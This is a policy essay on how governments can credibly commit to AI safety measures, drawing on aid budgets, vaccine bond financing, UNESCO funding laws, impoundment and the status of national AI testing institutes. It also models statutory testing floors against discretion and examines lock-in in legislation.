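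The target also distorted what counted as aid. International rules let governments count the cost of housing refugees during their first year in the country as aid. By 2023 this took up about £4.3 billion, more than a quarter of British aid. Because ministers treated 0.5% as a limit as well as a goal, money spent on hotels in Britain largely came out of programmes abroad, though ministers provided some extra money to partly offset this.

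### Borrowing against a pledge

The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) relies on the strongest kind of promise, a signed contract. Governments commit to pay it fixed sums, sometimes for 20 years or more. IFFIm sells bonds to investors, who lend because of those contracts, and passes the cash to Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. The governments' later payments help repay the investors.

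IFFIm (2026) lists 11 governments as sponsors, with about $9.7 billion in binding pledges payable through 2037. IFFIm has raised $11.3 billion from bonds since 2006. Britain, the largest donor, still owed its yearly payments when it cut other aid in 2021. A donor may reduce a payment if certain recipient countries fall far behind on their debts to the International Monetary Fund, but not because a new minister prefers another cause. A government that refused to pay would be breaking a financial contract, which might worry the investors who lend to that government.

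Suppose several governments pledged a combined $50 million a year for 20 years to build a joint laboratory for testing AI models. Investors charging 4% interest would lend about $680 million at once against those payments. The laboratory could then buy its computers in the first year, and no government could stop the project by changing its mind a year later. In Fearon's terms, the governments would have sunk much of the cost at the start.

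The arrangement would also be very rigid. If the laboratory's methods were obsolete after five years, the governments would still owe 15 payments, or $750 million. Vaccines suit this kind of finance because a measles vaccine bought today will still protect children in 20 years. A test for a particular generation of AI models probably won't stay useful for that long. Long pledges make more sense for things that do, such as secure buildings or the training of inspectors.

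Even IFFIm cannot rely on its old contracts forever. GlobalCapital's *IFFIm begins review of its future as Lay hands reins to Baker* (2026) reports that IFFIm needs new pledges, which current governments are free to refuse. The United States has never been an IFFIm donor. US officials generally can't commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated, so a president who wanted to join such a scheme would first need Congress to provide the money or authorise the contract.

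### Money that stops automatically

A budget law can also set conditions in advance that end payments. In 1990 Congress barred American funding for any United Nations agency that gave the Palestine Liberation Organization the same standing as a member state. A 1994 law extended the bar to agencies that gave full membership to any group without the internationally recognised attributes of a state. Neither law let the president waive it.

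On 31 October 2011 UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14. The United States stopped its funding the same day, withholding a $60 million payment due in November, according to *US Cuts Off Funding to UNESCO Over Palestine* (Spak, 2011). US contributions had made up 22% of the agency's budget, roughly $80 million a year. UNESCO's director-general pointed out that the money supported work the Americans wanted, such as teaching Afghan police officers to read.

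President Obama opposed Palestine's admission to UNESCO but wanted to keep funding the agency. He asked Congress for the power to waive the ban on funding it, and Congress did not grant it. In November 2013 the United States lost its vote in UNESCO's main decision-making body because of the missing payments, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). The country formally left at the end of 2018. Congress allowed a waiver in December 2022, and when the United States rejoined in 2023, it owed more than $600 million. President Trump has since announced that the country will leave again at the end of December 2026.

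The threat to cut funding was highly credible because the laws were public and no president could ignore them without defying Congress. UNESCO's members admitted Palestine anyway. The ban may have had more effect afterwards. The Palestinians have not become full members of the World Health Organization, for example, perhaps partly because of fear of another cutoff. At UNESCO, however, the law left American diplomats with less influence after the decision had already been made.

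Like the Wolf Amendment, the UNESCO laws gave the other side no realistic way to end the ban, since UNESCO could hardly have expelled a member it had just admitted. An automatic cutoff might work better in an AI agreement if American funding for a joint laboratory stopped when China barred inspectors and resumed when it let them back in.

### When a president refuses to spend

Even after Congress has provided money, a president may refuse to spend it, which is called impoundment. Richard Nixon did this so often that Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974. Under the act, a president who wants to cancel spending must send Congress a message. The president may then hold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session, but must release it if Congress has not agreed by then to cancel it.

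In July 2025, at Trump's request, Congress cancelled about $9 billion in approved spending, most of it foreign aid. The Senate could pass the bill by 51 votes to 48 because the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 exempts such bills from the usual 60-vote hurdle. A bare majority can therefore cancel a programme a few months after a minority-party senator bargained for it in the budget.

Trump then tried to cancel funding without a vote in Congress. On 29 August he proposed withdrawing $4.9 billion in foreign aid, much of which would expire when the financial year ended on 30 September, before Congress had its full 45 days to consider the proposal. CBS News reports that the Government Accountability Office called this manoeuvre, known as a pocket rescission, illegal.

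Aid groups were already suing over the frozen money. In early September a federal judge, Amir Ali, ordered the administration to commit about $4 billion before the deadline. He wrote that officials had some discretion over how to spend the money but none over "whether to spend the funds", according to SCOTUSblog.

On 26 September, four days before the money expired, the Supreme Court suspended his order by six votes to three. The majority thought the government had made a good enough case, at that early stage, that the 1974 act prevented the aid groups from suing. It also said the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the groups. Justice Elena Kagan objected in her dissent that the court had decided in less than three weeks and without oral argument, according to OPB's *Supreme Court allows Trump to withhold $4 billion in foreign aid* (2025).

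The court called its view preliminary, and no later ruling seems to have settled whether a pocket rescission is lawful. A legal commentator at SCOTUSblog called the government's reading of the act "utterly implausible". But if that reading stands, the intended recipients can't use the act to get the money. The head of the Government Accountability Office can sue, but must first give Congress 25 days' notice. The office has sued under the act only once, in 1975, and the case ended without a ruling on the main question because the government released the money.

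An American appropriation now looks less reliable to a foreign government than it did before 2025. If Congress provided one year's money for joint AI testing, a president who disliked the programme could leave some of it unspent until late August and then ask Congress to cancel it. Congress could make this harder by keeping the money available for several years, so that it would not expire during the 45 days allowed for considering the request, but officials could still spend it slowly.

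The Supreme Court relied partly on the president's authority over foreign affairs. Money for a domestic office that tests American models might therefore be somewhat safer than money for a joint project with China, even if the same act provided both.

### What stands behind the AI testing bodies

The United States has the most advanced AI companies but one of the weaker government bodies for testing their models. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress has never passed a law to establish it.

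For 2026 Congress provided "up to" $10 million for the center, which sets a maximum but no minimum. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received the same amount in each of the two previous years. NIST can spend up to $55 million on its wider AI research in 2026, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, so some related work has other funding.

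The center's troubles show how easily an administration can reorganize a body that has no basis in statute. In April 2026 officials hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the center has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In October the White House was planning to bring over three of the center's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A foreign institute that had arranged joint tests with the center might have trouble finding out whom to contact.

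The Associated Press reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the American center's budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the British institute. But no statute establishes it either. It is part of the science department and is funded from that department's multi-year settlement, so ministers could shrink it without asking Parliament to repeal a law. The technology secretary said in 2024 that he would use legislation to make the institute more independent, but Parliament has not passed such a law.

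The EU's AI Office has a firmer legal position. The European Commission set it up by an internal decision in January 2024, and the AI Act then gave the Commission duties that the office carries out. The Commission could reorganise the office, but it would still have to supervise the companies. The Commission says the office has employed more than 125 people. Its money comes largely from the Commission's staff budget and an EU digital programme, both within a seven-year budget framework that ends in 2027, so EU governments have to settle its longer-term funding soon.

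| Body | Legal basis | Money | Easiest way to weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center (formerly CAISI) | Executive decision | $10 million for 2026, by yearly vote | Move or dismiss its staff, or spend less than the maximum |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department | About $80 million a year, within a multi-year settlement | Move money within the department |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, with duties under the AI Act | Part of the EU's seven-year framework | Assign it too few staff for its duties |

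### Putting the American center into law

Several bills would establish the American center in law. The furthest along is H.R. 9363, which Obernolte sponsored and the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June 2026. It would rename the center again and place it within NIST by law. In January, Obernolte called it "unhealthy" for every new administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a similar bill in February.

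H.R. 9363 authorises $20 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2032. In American budgeting, an authorisation sets how much Congress may later provide but supplies no money, so the center would still depend on a separate appropriation each year. Congress could appropriate only $10 million, or nothing.

The right amount is also uncertain. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte proposed raising the figure to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody yet knew how much the center would need. The broader draft law that he and Trahan published in June would authorise $100 million a year, but only for 2027 to 2029.

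A larger budget may not be enough to attract leading researchers. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the center use special hiring rules for at most 15 technical experts and pay them no more than the vice president earns. AI companies can pay their leading researchers many times that. Obernolte also offered an amendment to remove the cap of 15, then withdrew it too.

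The June text would let the center's director share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries that American law treats as adversaries, including China. It doesn't expressly forbid contact with institutes in those countries, but a cautious director would probably avoid it. If the bill passed, any exchange of testing methods between Bessent and the Chinese might have to go ahead without the government's main experts.

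American companies would still decide whether to submit their models, because the bill gives the center no power to regulate. Any information they provided would stay confidential, and no American authority could use it to regulate the related activity. These protections might encourage companies to cooperate, but a president still could not promise that every dangerous model would be tested.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, House Republicans still hoped in late November to pass the summer's legislation, including $100 million a year for the center, before the new Congress meets on 3 January.

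### A third of research budgets for safety

Some scientists want to reserve a share of all AI research spending for safety, which would avoid arguments over yearly sums. In October 2023 a group of Western and Chinese researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund independent safety research in at least the same proportion. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues again asked companies and public funders for one-third in the journal *Science* in 2024.

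A fixed share lets safety funding grow with spending on AI. If a government reserves a third of its AI research budget for safety and raises that budget from $3 billion to $6 billion, safety research rises from $1 billion to $2 billion without a new political fight. Countries of different sizes can also agree on a share more easily than on a fixed sum. China and the United States could both promise a third, even if one of them spent much more in total.

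A fixed share does not protect safety research when the whole budget shrinks. If the government in the example cut its spending to $1.5 billion, funding for safety research would fall by half, to $500 million, even though its share would be unchanged and the models already in use would be no less dangerous.

Nobody has shown that a third is the right proportion either. It may be a sensible demand, since most estimates put current safety spending far lower, but a law would have to apply it to very different organisations. A company might spend most of its research budget on computing power to train one large model, and its safety researchers might not have good uses for half that amount. If the main shortage were inspectors or engineers who could investigate incidents, a law that reserved money for research would fund the wrong work.

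Relabelling is probably the greater danger. A company that spends $10 billion on AI research, including $1 billion on safety, would need to move another $2.3 billion to safety to reach a third. It could fund new safety work or reclassify existing work on making its products more reliable and harder to hack. Much of that work does improve safety, so an auditor would find it hard to decide how much of it to count. The company could also lower its reported research total by recording some research costs as ordinary business spending. British aid shows that governments reclassify spending in similar ways even when the rules are public and international.

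OpenAI's experience suggests that a promise of even a generous share can go unmet. In July 2023 it promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing several people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to that amount. OpenAI had already broken up the team by the time of the report. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept its promise, because it had not published how much computing power it had or how much the team used.

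A promise to spend a third of research budgets on safety would be stronger if governments agreed on what counted as safety work and let independent auditors examine the accounts. The auditors would need access to companies' research plans as well as their spending totals, and rival governments may find that hard to grant each other. A narrower promise would be easier to check, such as each country agreeing to pay for a certain number of trained incident investigators whom the other side could meet.

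## When binding is worth the loss of flexibility

A law that fixes the strictness of an AI safety rule stops later governments from weakening the rule, but also from correcting it. Whether the law is worthwhile depends on how tempted those governments will be to relax the rule and how much they will learn that lawmakers didn't know when they wrote it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for inflation, saving and public debt.

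### Houses on a flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never build flood defences there. But people know that the government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build anyway.

Suppose a government announces that it will not build a levee to protect a floodplain. Living there is worth 10 to the owners, a flood would cost them 30, and a levee would cost taxpayers 15. If the owners believed the announcement, they would stay away and nobody would gain or lose. Once they have built, however, it is sensible for the government to spend 15 to prevent a loss of 30. The owners gain 10 and taxpayers lose 15, so the country ends up 5 worse off than if nobody had built. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this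 loss.

A limit on AI training could fail in the same way. If a company has already spent billions of dollars on a model that exceeds the limit, the government may allow its release with expensive safeguards rather than waste the investment. A company that expects this will train the model.

In the formal argument, people make a decision x₁ in the first period and the government chooses a policy π₂ in the second. By then x₁ is fixed, so the government picks the best π₂ given x₁. But people chose x₁ while anticipating π₂, so a government that could commit itself at the start would also consider the effect of π₂ on x₁. The two approaches lead to the same policy only if the expected π₂ doesn't affect x₁, or if changing x₁ wouldn't affect welfare.

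Kydland and Prescott stress that this can happen even to a competent, well-meaning government. In their main example, the government wants low unemployment, which it can get only by creating more inflation than people expect. People anticipate this, so inflation rises and unemployment stays the same. The argument helped earn them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

They proposed simple rules as a remedy, so that "it is obvious when a policymaker deviates from the policy". They suggested that Congress could legislate such rules with a two-year delay before they took effect, which would leave little room for decisions made to suit the moment. That delay would be awkward for AI, because the models a rule was written for might be obsolete before it applied.

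### A model of a safety rule

Kydland and Prescott's argument favours rules, but it leaves out what a government loses when it can't respond to new information. A small model can include both this loss and the benefit of commitment.

Suppose a law governs how many weeks of independent testing a new AI model needs before release, and nobody knows the right number when the legislature votes. The right number is 10 + 5t weeks, where t is the right strictness and is equally likely to lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The right number is therefore between 5 and 15 weeks.

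The government later learns t but is tempted to be lax and prefers t − b. If b is 0.7, it wants 3.5 weeks less testing than it should require. The loss is the squared distance between the strictness it applies and t, so large mistakes count for much more than small ones. The table gives the average loss under four kinds of law.

| Law | b = 0.3 | b = 0.7 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 0.090 | 0.490 | 1.000 |
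| Rigid rule at 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Floor at b − 1, with freedom above it | 0.072 | 0.261 | 0.333 |
| Rule at 0, with an exit priced at 1.96 | 0.333 | 0.297 | 0.477 |

Under full discretion, the government is always too lax by b, so the loss is b². A rigid rule at 0 doesn't vary with the temptation or the new information, so its loss is the average of t², which is 1/3. Discretion is therefore better when b is below about 0.58.

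The statutory floor sets a minimum strictness of b − 1 and lets the government choose anything above it. When t is greater than 2b − 1, which has a probability of 1 − b, the government chooses freely and the loss is b². When t is lower, the floor binds, which adds b³/3 to the average loss. The average loss is therefore b²(1 − b) + b³/3, or b² − ⅔b³. When b is 0.7, that is 0.147 + 0.114, or 0.261. The formula holds for b up to 1. At that point the floor is 0 and the government never wants to exceed it, so the floor has the same effect as the rigid rule.

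The exit lets the government abandon the rule by accepting a penalty, here 1.96. It will do so when following the rule would cause a larger loss by its own standards, which happens when its preferred strictness is more than 1.4 away from 0. With b at 0.7, this happens only when t is below −0.7, or 15% of the time. Those cases contribute 0.15 × 0.49, or 0.074, and the rest contribute 0.224, for a total of 0.297 after rounding. With b at 0.3, the government never uses the exit.

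### Why the floor does better

A government tempted to shorten testing still requires more of it when a model is more dangerous. If a model turns out to need 14.5 weeks of testing, a government with b at 0.7 will require 11, while the rigid rule requires only 10. The floor lets the government require the longer period.

The floor restricts the government when it wants very little testing, which is when its judgement is least trustworthy. The right amount of testing is never below five weeks, so a government that asks for three must be giving in to temptation. A five-week floor therefore does no harm, and by itself it cuts the loss from 0.490 to 0.376.

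Raising the floor further will sometimes force the government to test too much, but up to a point it does more good than harm. The best floor for b = 0.7 is −0.3, or 8.5 weeks. It binds whenever the right amount of testing is between 5 and 12 weeks. Since that range averages 8.5 weeks, the floor is right on average, though too high for some models and too low for others.

The legislature has to estimate the temptation, b, to set this floor, and overestimating it is the worse mistake when compared with full discretion. If the legislature sets the floor for a temptation of 0.7 and the true figure is 0.3, the loss is 0.107, slightly more than under full discretion. If it sets the floor for 0.3 and the true figure is 0.7, the loss is 0.307, which is still less than under either full discretion or the rigid rule. A legislature unsure of the temptation might reasonably choose a fairly low floor.

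### Saving, inflation and a general result

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, prove a more general version of this result for someone who wants to save but will be tempted to spend. The person will later learn how badly they need the money, but nobody else can check. If others could check, a contract could state how much to save in each case. Amador and colleagues find that the best set of choices to leave the person always includes a minimum level of savings, which rises as temptation grows.

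In the simplest case, need has only two levels. Suppose an ordinary need has a weight of 0.8 and an urgent one a weight of 1.2, so the first is two-thirds of the second. If temptation makes the person value the future at less than two-thirds of its proper weight, it is best to allow only one level of saving. If temptation is weaker, the person should keep some choice.

When there are many possible levels of need, the best policy is to set only a minimum, provided that the likelihood of greater needs doesn't fall too steeply. A uniform distribution, like the one in the testing model, meets this condition. When the condition isn't met, a law can do better by also ruling out some choices in the middle. A testing law might then permit nine weeks or twelve but nothing in between.

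Amador and colleagues apply the result to governments that value public spending more than their citizens do, where the equivalent law is a spending cap. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) similarly concludes that the law should cap inflation and leave the central bank free below the cap. The bank should have less freedom as its temptation to inflate grows relative to the importance of its private information, and in extreme cases it should have none. Orphanides (1999) also found that when discretion offers useful flexibility, a rule is best only in certain circumstances.

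### Paying to leave

Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, write that a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments is the loss they would suffer from breaking them. Allowing exit for a known penalty is a way to limit that loss.

An exit helps only if the penalty for using it is high enough. In the testing model with b at 0.7, a penalty of 0.49 would leave the government tempted to exit half the time, and the loss would rise to 0.412, worse than with no exit at all. In practice the penalty can be very low, as when the president escaped the TikTok law by telling officials not to enforce it.

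The figure of 0.297 leaves out the penalty for breaking the rule, which is reasonable if the penalty falls only on the politicians who break it. If the penalty is a real loss to the country, such as a damaged alliance, it adds 0.15 × 1.96 and brings the total to 0.591, and full discretion would be better.

In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann described an arrangement in which a government appoints a central banker who is more averse to inflation than it is, but keeps the power to overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. After a small shock, overruling isn't worth the penalty, so the banker acts freely. After a large one, the government could credibly threaten to step in, so the banker gives way just enough to make that unnecessary. In equilibrium, the government never overrules the banker and never incurs the penalty.

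Suppose a testing regulator applies the ten-week rule and relaxes it only as far as it must to avoid being overruled. If the government faces a penalty of 0.49 for overruling it and b is 0.7, the regulator keeps to ten weeks when the right answer is ten or more. When the right answer is lower, the threat of being overruled moves the regulator to exactly that answer. The average loss falls to 0.167, compared with 0.261 under the floor and 0.412 under an ordinary exit with the same penalty. The regulator limits the government to a compromise, whereas an exit gives the government everything it wants once it accepts the penalty.

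So the floor is no longer the best of these laws if a regulator can bargain with the government in this way. But the regulator must know how much the government wants and how large a penalty it would face for overruling, and legislators can't set the political penalty for breaking a rule as precisely as a fine. If overruling carried no penalty, the arrangement would give the same result as full discretion.

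*Macroeconomics and Politics Revisited* (Lossani, Natale and Tirelli, 1996) adds two parties with different views on inflation to Lohmann's model. How often the central bank can act freely depends on which party wins the election, and workers take that uncertainty into account when they negotiate their wages. Lossani, Natale and Tirelli think this describes the US Federal Reserve, which seems to face its strongest political pressure in bad economic times. A foreign government relying on an American AI regulator would likewise have to guess how freely the regulator could act under the next president, especially in a crisis.

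### When the right rule drifts

The same law would remain the best one if the government faced a new decision every year instead of only one, and each year's t was independent of the last. Each new government would willingly keep the law, as long as it had to decide whether to keep it before learning its own t.

When one year's conditions help predict the next year's, as they surely do for AI, the best rule at the outset is no longer one that later governments would choose to keep. Halac and Yared (2014) find this in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, which studies a government that is tempted to overspend and whose spending needs tend to persist.

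Under the best rule, a government that claims an emergency and spends heavily gets excessively lax limits the following year. This threat discourages false claims because a government that is lying about its needs will probably have low needs next year too, when lax limits would do the most harm. A government in a real emergency will probably still need the money, so lax limits harm it less. The threat works only if the law prevents a return to a sensible limit the next year, even though everyone would be better off with one by then. In the long run, repeated emergencies under this rule can drive the government to the maximum debt it can carry.

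A legislature could threaten to drop its testing requirements for a year to discourage false claims that little testing is needed. This would be hard to recommend for AI safety, because a dangerous model might appear during that year.

Halac and Yared also describe a simpler rule that each government would choose for itself in advance, a debt limit that depends on the current debt and the previous year's conditions. The AI equivalent would be a floor that the legislature resets as evidence comes in. Suppose b is 0.3, so the original floor is 6.5 weeks. A year later, officials learn that models needed 12.5 weeks, and they expect this year's figure to be within two weeks of that. A government with b at 0.3 will now require at least nine weeks even without a floor, so the old floor never binds and the loss is 0.090, the same as under discretion. A new floor of 12 weeks would halve the loss to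 0.045.

### Does the result carry over to AI?

Nobody seems to have measured how strongly governments are tempted to weaken an AI safety rule, or how uncertain the risks are. The temptation and the uncertainty are probably both large. A government that believes a rival is catching up has a reason to shorten its safety tests, and experts disagree widely about how dangerous the next models will be.

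If the temptation b and the uncertainty both double, the losses under discretion, the rigid rule and the best floor all quadruple. An exit penalty of 1.96 would then be too low. With b at 1.4, the government would use the exit half the time, and the loss would be 1.647, worse than the rigid rule's 1.333. The penalty would also have to quadruple for the exit to keep its rank. The ranking of the other three depends only on the ratio of temptation to uncertainty, which is likely to differ from one promise to another. Suppose that for a duty to report break-ins by AI agents, b is 0.7 but the right strictness lies within 0.5 of the best guess. The temptation then exceeds the uncertainty, and a rigid rule is best, with a loss of 0.083 against 0.490 for discretion. For a cap on the computation used in training, the right answer might lie anywhere within 3 units of the best guess. With the same b,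 a rigid cap would lose 3.0, about six times as much as discretion, and even the best floor would lose 0.414, only slightly less than discretion.

People also disagree about which way governments tend to err. Officials might be too strict, because the public blames them for an accident but seldom notices a useful product that never appeared. Suppose b is 0.7 and the next government is equally likely to be too lax or too strict by that amount. The floor doesn't restrain a strict government, so the floor's average loss rises to 0.376, which is worse than the rigid rule's 0.333. Adding a ceiling, so that the law required at least 8.5 weeks of testing and allowed at most 11.5, would bring the loss back to 0.261. *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited* deals with a similar problem in monetary policy, where a central bank can be tempted towards too much inflation in normal times and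 too little when interest rates are near zero, and finds that the best rule is a compromise between the two.

Some mistakes may be impossible to undo, so suppose an error on the lax side counts four times as much as an equal error on the strict side. With b at 0.3, the best floor rises from 6.5 weeks to 8. With b at 0.7, the best law is a fixed rule of about 11.7 weeks, and the government's freedom to respond has no value. Someone who thinks losing the lead to China would be the irreversible mistake would instead put the extra weight on errors on the strict side, and with b at 0.7 the best floor would then be 6.75 weeks. The two sides could agree on the temptation and the likely dangers and still want laws about five weeks apart.

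The case for binding reverses most completely when the right answer has no known minimum. Amador and colleagues note that if needs have no upper limit and extreme ones are common enough, full flexibility can be the best policy. The same happens in the testing model if the right strictness has no lower limit. Suppose that in the cases where a floor binds, t lies on average one unit below the point where it starts to bind, with lower values steadily less likely. With b at 0.7, the average loss in those cases is 1.09 with the floor and 0.49 under discretion, so every floor does harm, however low it is.

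A mandatory 8.5 weeks of testing can be too long by at most 8.5 weeks, but even that delay could be disastrous if attackers were using a flaw in a widely deployed model and its developer had a new version that fixed the flaw. A legislature that can't rule out such cases has a good reason to provide for emergencies, even if it distrusts its successors.

A foreign partner adds a reason to bind that none of these models includes. China could read an American testing law, but it wouldn't know how much testing American models needed. If the United States required 10.5 weeks under full discretion, China couldn't tell whether an honest government had chosen correctly or a government with b at 0.7 had chosen 10.5 when the right answer was 14. But China could count on any minimum in the law, provided it could check that officials applied it.

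Suppose China will cooperate only if it can count on ten weeks. With b at 0.7, raising the floor from 8.5 weeks to ten increases the loss from 0.261 to 0.297, which is justified if China's cooperation is worth more than 0.036. The higher floor gives China the same guarantee as the rigid rule, but with a smaller loss than the rigid rule's 0.333, because the government can still be stricter when it sees a danger. With b at 0.3, the loss from a ten-week floor would be 0.203, more than twice the loss under discretion. A government with little temptation might still accept that floor to win over a partner that could not tell how honest it was.

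An exit option would weaken the guarantee, but China could learn something from its use. If the penalty for leaving is 1.96 and b is 0.7, a government leaves the rule only when the right answer is below 6.5 weeks, so its departure would be evidence that conditions had changed a great deal. If the penalty were 0.49, the same government would leave whenever the right answer was below ten weeks, and China would learn much less from its departure.

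## Whether legislated AI safety programmes can be revised later

Resetting a testing floor as evidence comes in keeps much of the benefit of binding with fewer of the drawbacks, but only if legislators actually do it. They might be unable to change the law, change it too late, or make it worse. American experience mostly contradicts the first concern, but the concern about delay is better founded. The few AI laws that legislatures have revised so far changed quickly and mostly became less demanding, so a foreign partner may have more reason to worry that a law will be weakened than that it will be too hard to change.

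### How a programme gets stuck

Lock-in occurs when a policy persists because changing it has become too costly, even though a better one is known. Suppose a law requires AI developers to run a particular safety test that costs each one $10 million a year. Researchers then invent a better test that costs $8 million a year, but a developer would have to spend $15 million retraining staff and rebuilding its tools. Over five years the switch would save $10 million and cost $15 million, so the developer opposes it. A new company would choose the better test because it would have nothing to rebuild.

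The officials who administer the old test and the contractors who run it depend on it for their jobs. They also know the most about it, so legislators will probably ask them whether to keep it.

Legislative time is scarce. Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills in each two-year term and pass a few hundred, and fixing a rule that is merely out of date rarely seems urgent. Even people who want strong safety laws may prefer to leave an outdated one alone, because their opponents could use the revision to weaken the rest of it.

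These obstacles do the most harm when a law depends on a measure that technical progress makes outdated. California's reporting law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose developers halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. After five years, they could match a model at that threshold with about 3% of the computation, and the law would not cover the new model. As chips became cheaper, many models that were unremarkable for their time would also pass the threshold. Unless an official body can change the number, the legislature has to find time to do it.

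### Why an early lead can last

The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a technology can win a market through luck and then keep it. His model also applies to safety tests. Suppose half of all developers prefer to judge a model's danger by its training computation and half prefer to test its capabilities, and each developer rates their preferred method 3 points higher than the other. A method also gains a point for every developer already using it, since tools and trained staff become easier to find. Developers choose one at a time, in random order.

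Once one method is four users ahead, even developers who would otherwise prefer the other method choose it, so its lead can only grow. This takes 16 choices on average. The two methods are equally likely to win, regardless of which would serve the public better. A statute that names one method gives it a decisive lead from the start.

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics is even more prone to lock-in than markets. Bad laws don't face the competition that takes customers away from companies with bad products. Politicians seldom plan beyond the next election, so they have little reason to accept the immediate drawbacks of a reform that will pay off later. They also deliberately make some institutions hard to change, so that their opponents can't easily undo them.

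Lawmakers may not need to be very sure of an AI safety rule before passing it, because a policy can also create opponents. *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015), by Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver, describes several ways this happens. A law may impose unexpected losses on groups organised well enough to fight back. Politicians can then win votes by blaming the law for those losses, since voters tend to notice a loss more than a gain of the same size. New alternatives may also make the existing policy look worse than it did.

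The Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, shows both processes. Many people expected it to be nearly impossible to dismantle once it was providing benefits, and its core has survived. But Congress and the courts have removed or cut back several of its most important provisions, some before they took effect (Scheffler 2024). Scheffler attributes this partly to a trade-off between enacting a law and entrenching it, because choices that helped the law pass left parts of it easier to remove.

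One such provision was a tax on expensive employer health plans. Congress passed it in 2010 with a start date of 2018, postponed it twice, and repealed it in December 2019 before anyone had paid it. A late start makes a law easier to pass because the costs seem distant. It also gives opponents years to organise before anyone has invested in complying or seen any benefit.

### How often Congress ends programmes

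In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked how long all 2,059 programmes that the US government established between 1971 and 2003 lasted. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4% to 5% chance of being altered or ended, including a 1% chance of being ended, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*.

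At those rates, about 90% of programmes would still exist after ten years, but only 60% to 66% would be unchanged. Programmes became increasingly secure after about a decade, partly because interest groups and officials had built up around them by then. Lock-in theory predicts this pattern, though a programme may also last because it works.

Programmes were much more likely to be ended when control of Congress changed hands, especially when the new majority's views were far from those of the Congress that had created them. Terminations rose in the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency, when Republicans had just taken the Senate and gained 35 seats in the House, and again after the Republican victories of the 1990s.

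An American AI law would therefore probably be easiest to change in its first few years. If Democrats passed one in 2027 with few Republican votes, it would be especially at risk if Republicans won back Congress in 2028. The bill to establish the government's testing center looks safer because members of both parties on the House Science Committee voted for it.

The averages may also make AI rules look more durable than they are. When a programme pays grants, the recipients will defend it. A duty to report incidents burdens companies and benefits the public in ways few people will notice, so fewer people would defend it. The duty might survive anyway, because repeal takes the same scarce legislative time as reform.

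### Fourteen years to change a satellite rule

Even if Congress can change a law, it may take too long to do so. The best-known American case concerns commercial satellites. The State Department controlled their export as if they were weapons for most of the period from 1976 to 1996, when the Clinton administration moved them to the Commerce Department's lighter rules. That same year, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed, and engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes helped investigate that failure and an earlier one. Many in Congress feared that the engineers had also helped China improve its missiles.

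Congress responded with the defence act of October 1998, which put satellites back under the arms rules from March 1999. Presidents can normally remove an item from the list of controlled weapons when it stops being sensitive. Satellites became the only items on the list that they could not remove, according to the White House's *Release of National Security Report on Revising U.S. Export Controls on Satellites*.

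American companies then lost market share to foreign competitors. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) gives several measures of their worldwide share.

| Measure of the US share | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
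| The same, counting only those in high (geosynchronous) orbit | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

Many companies blamed the export rules. Officials refused fewer than 1% of licence applications between 2003 and 2006, but companies reported in the laboratory's survey that they had lost $2.35 billion in foreign sales, mainly because approvals took so long. That was about 17% of the industry's foreign sales. Smaller suppliers found compliance costs especially heavy.

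The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* names some of the customers who left American suppliers. Telesat Canada, tired of the paperwork, ordered a satellite from the European company Astrium. The satellite operator Arabsat also chose Astrium over its usual American supplier. The French company Alcatel announced a satellite without American parts, which it called "ITAR-free" after the initials of the US arms regulations. Alcatel's market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004.

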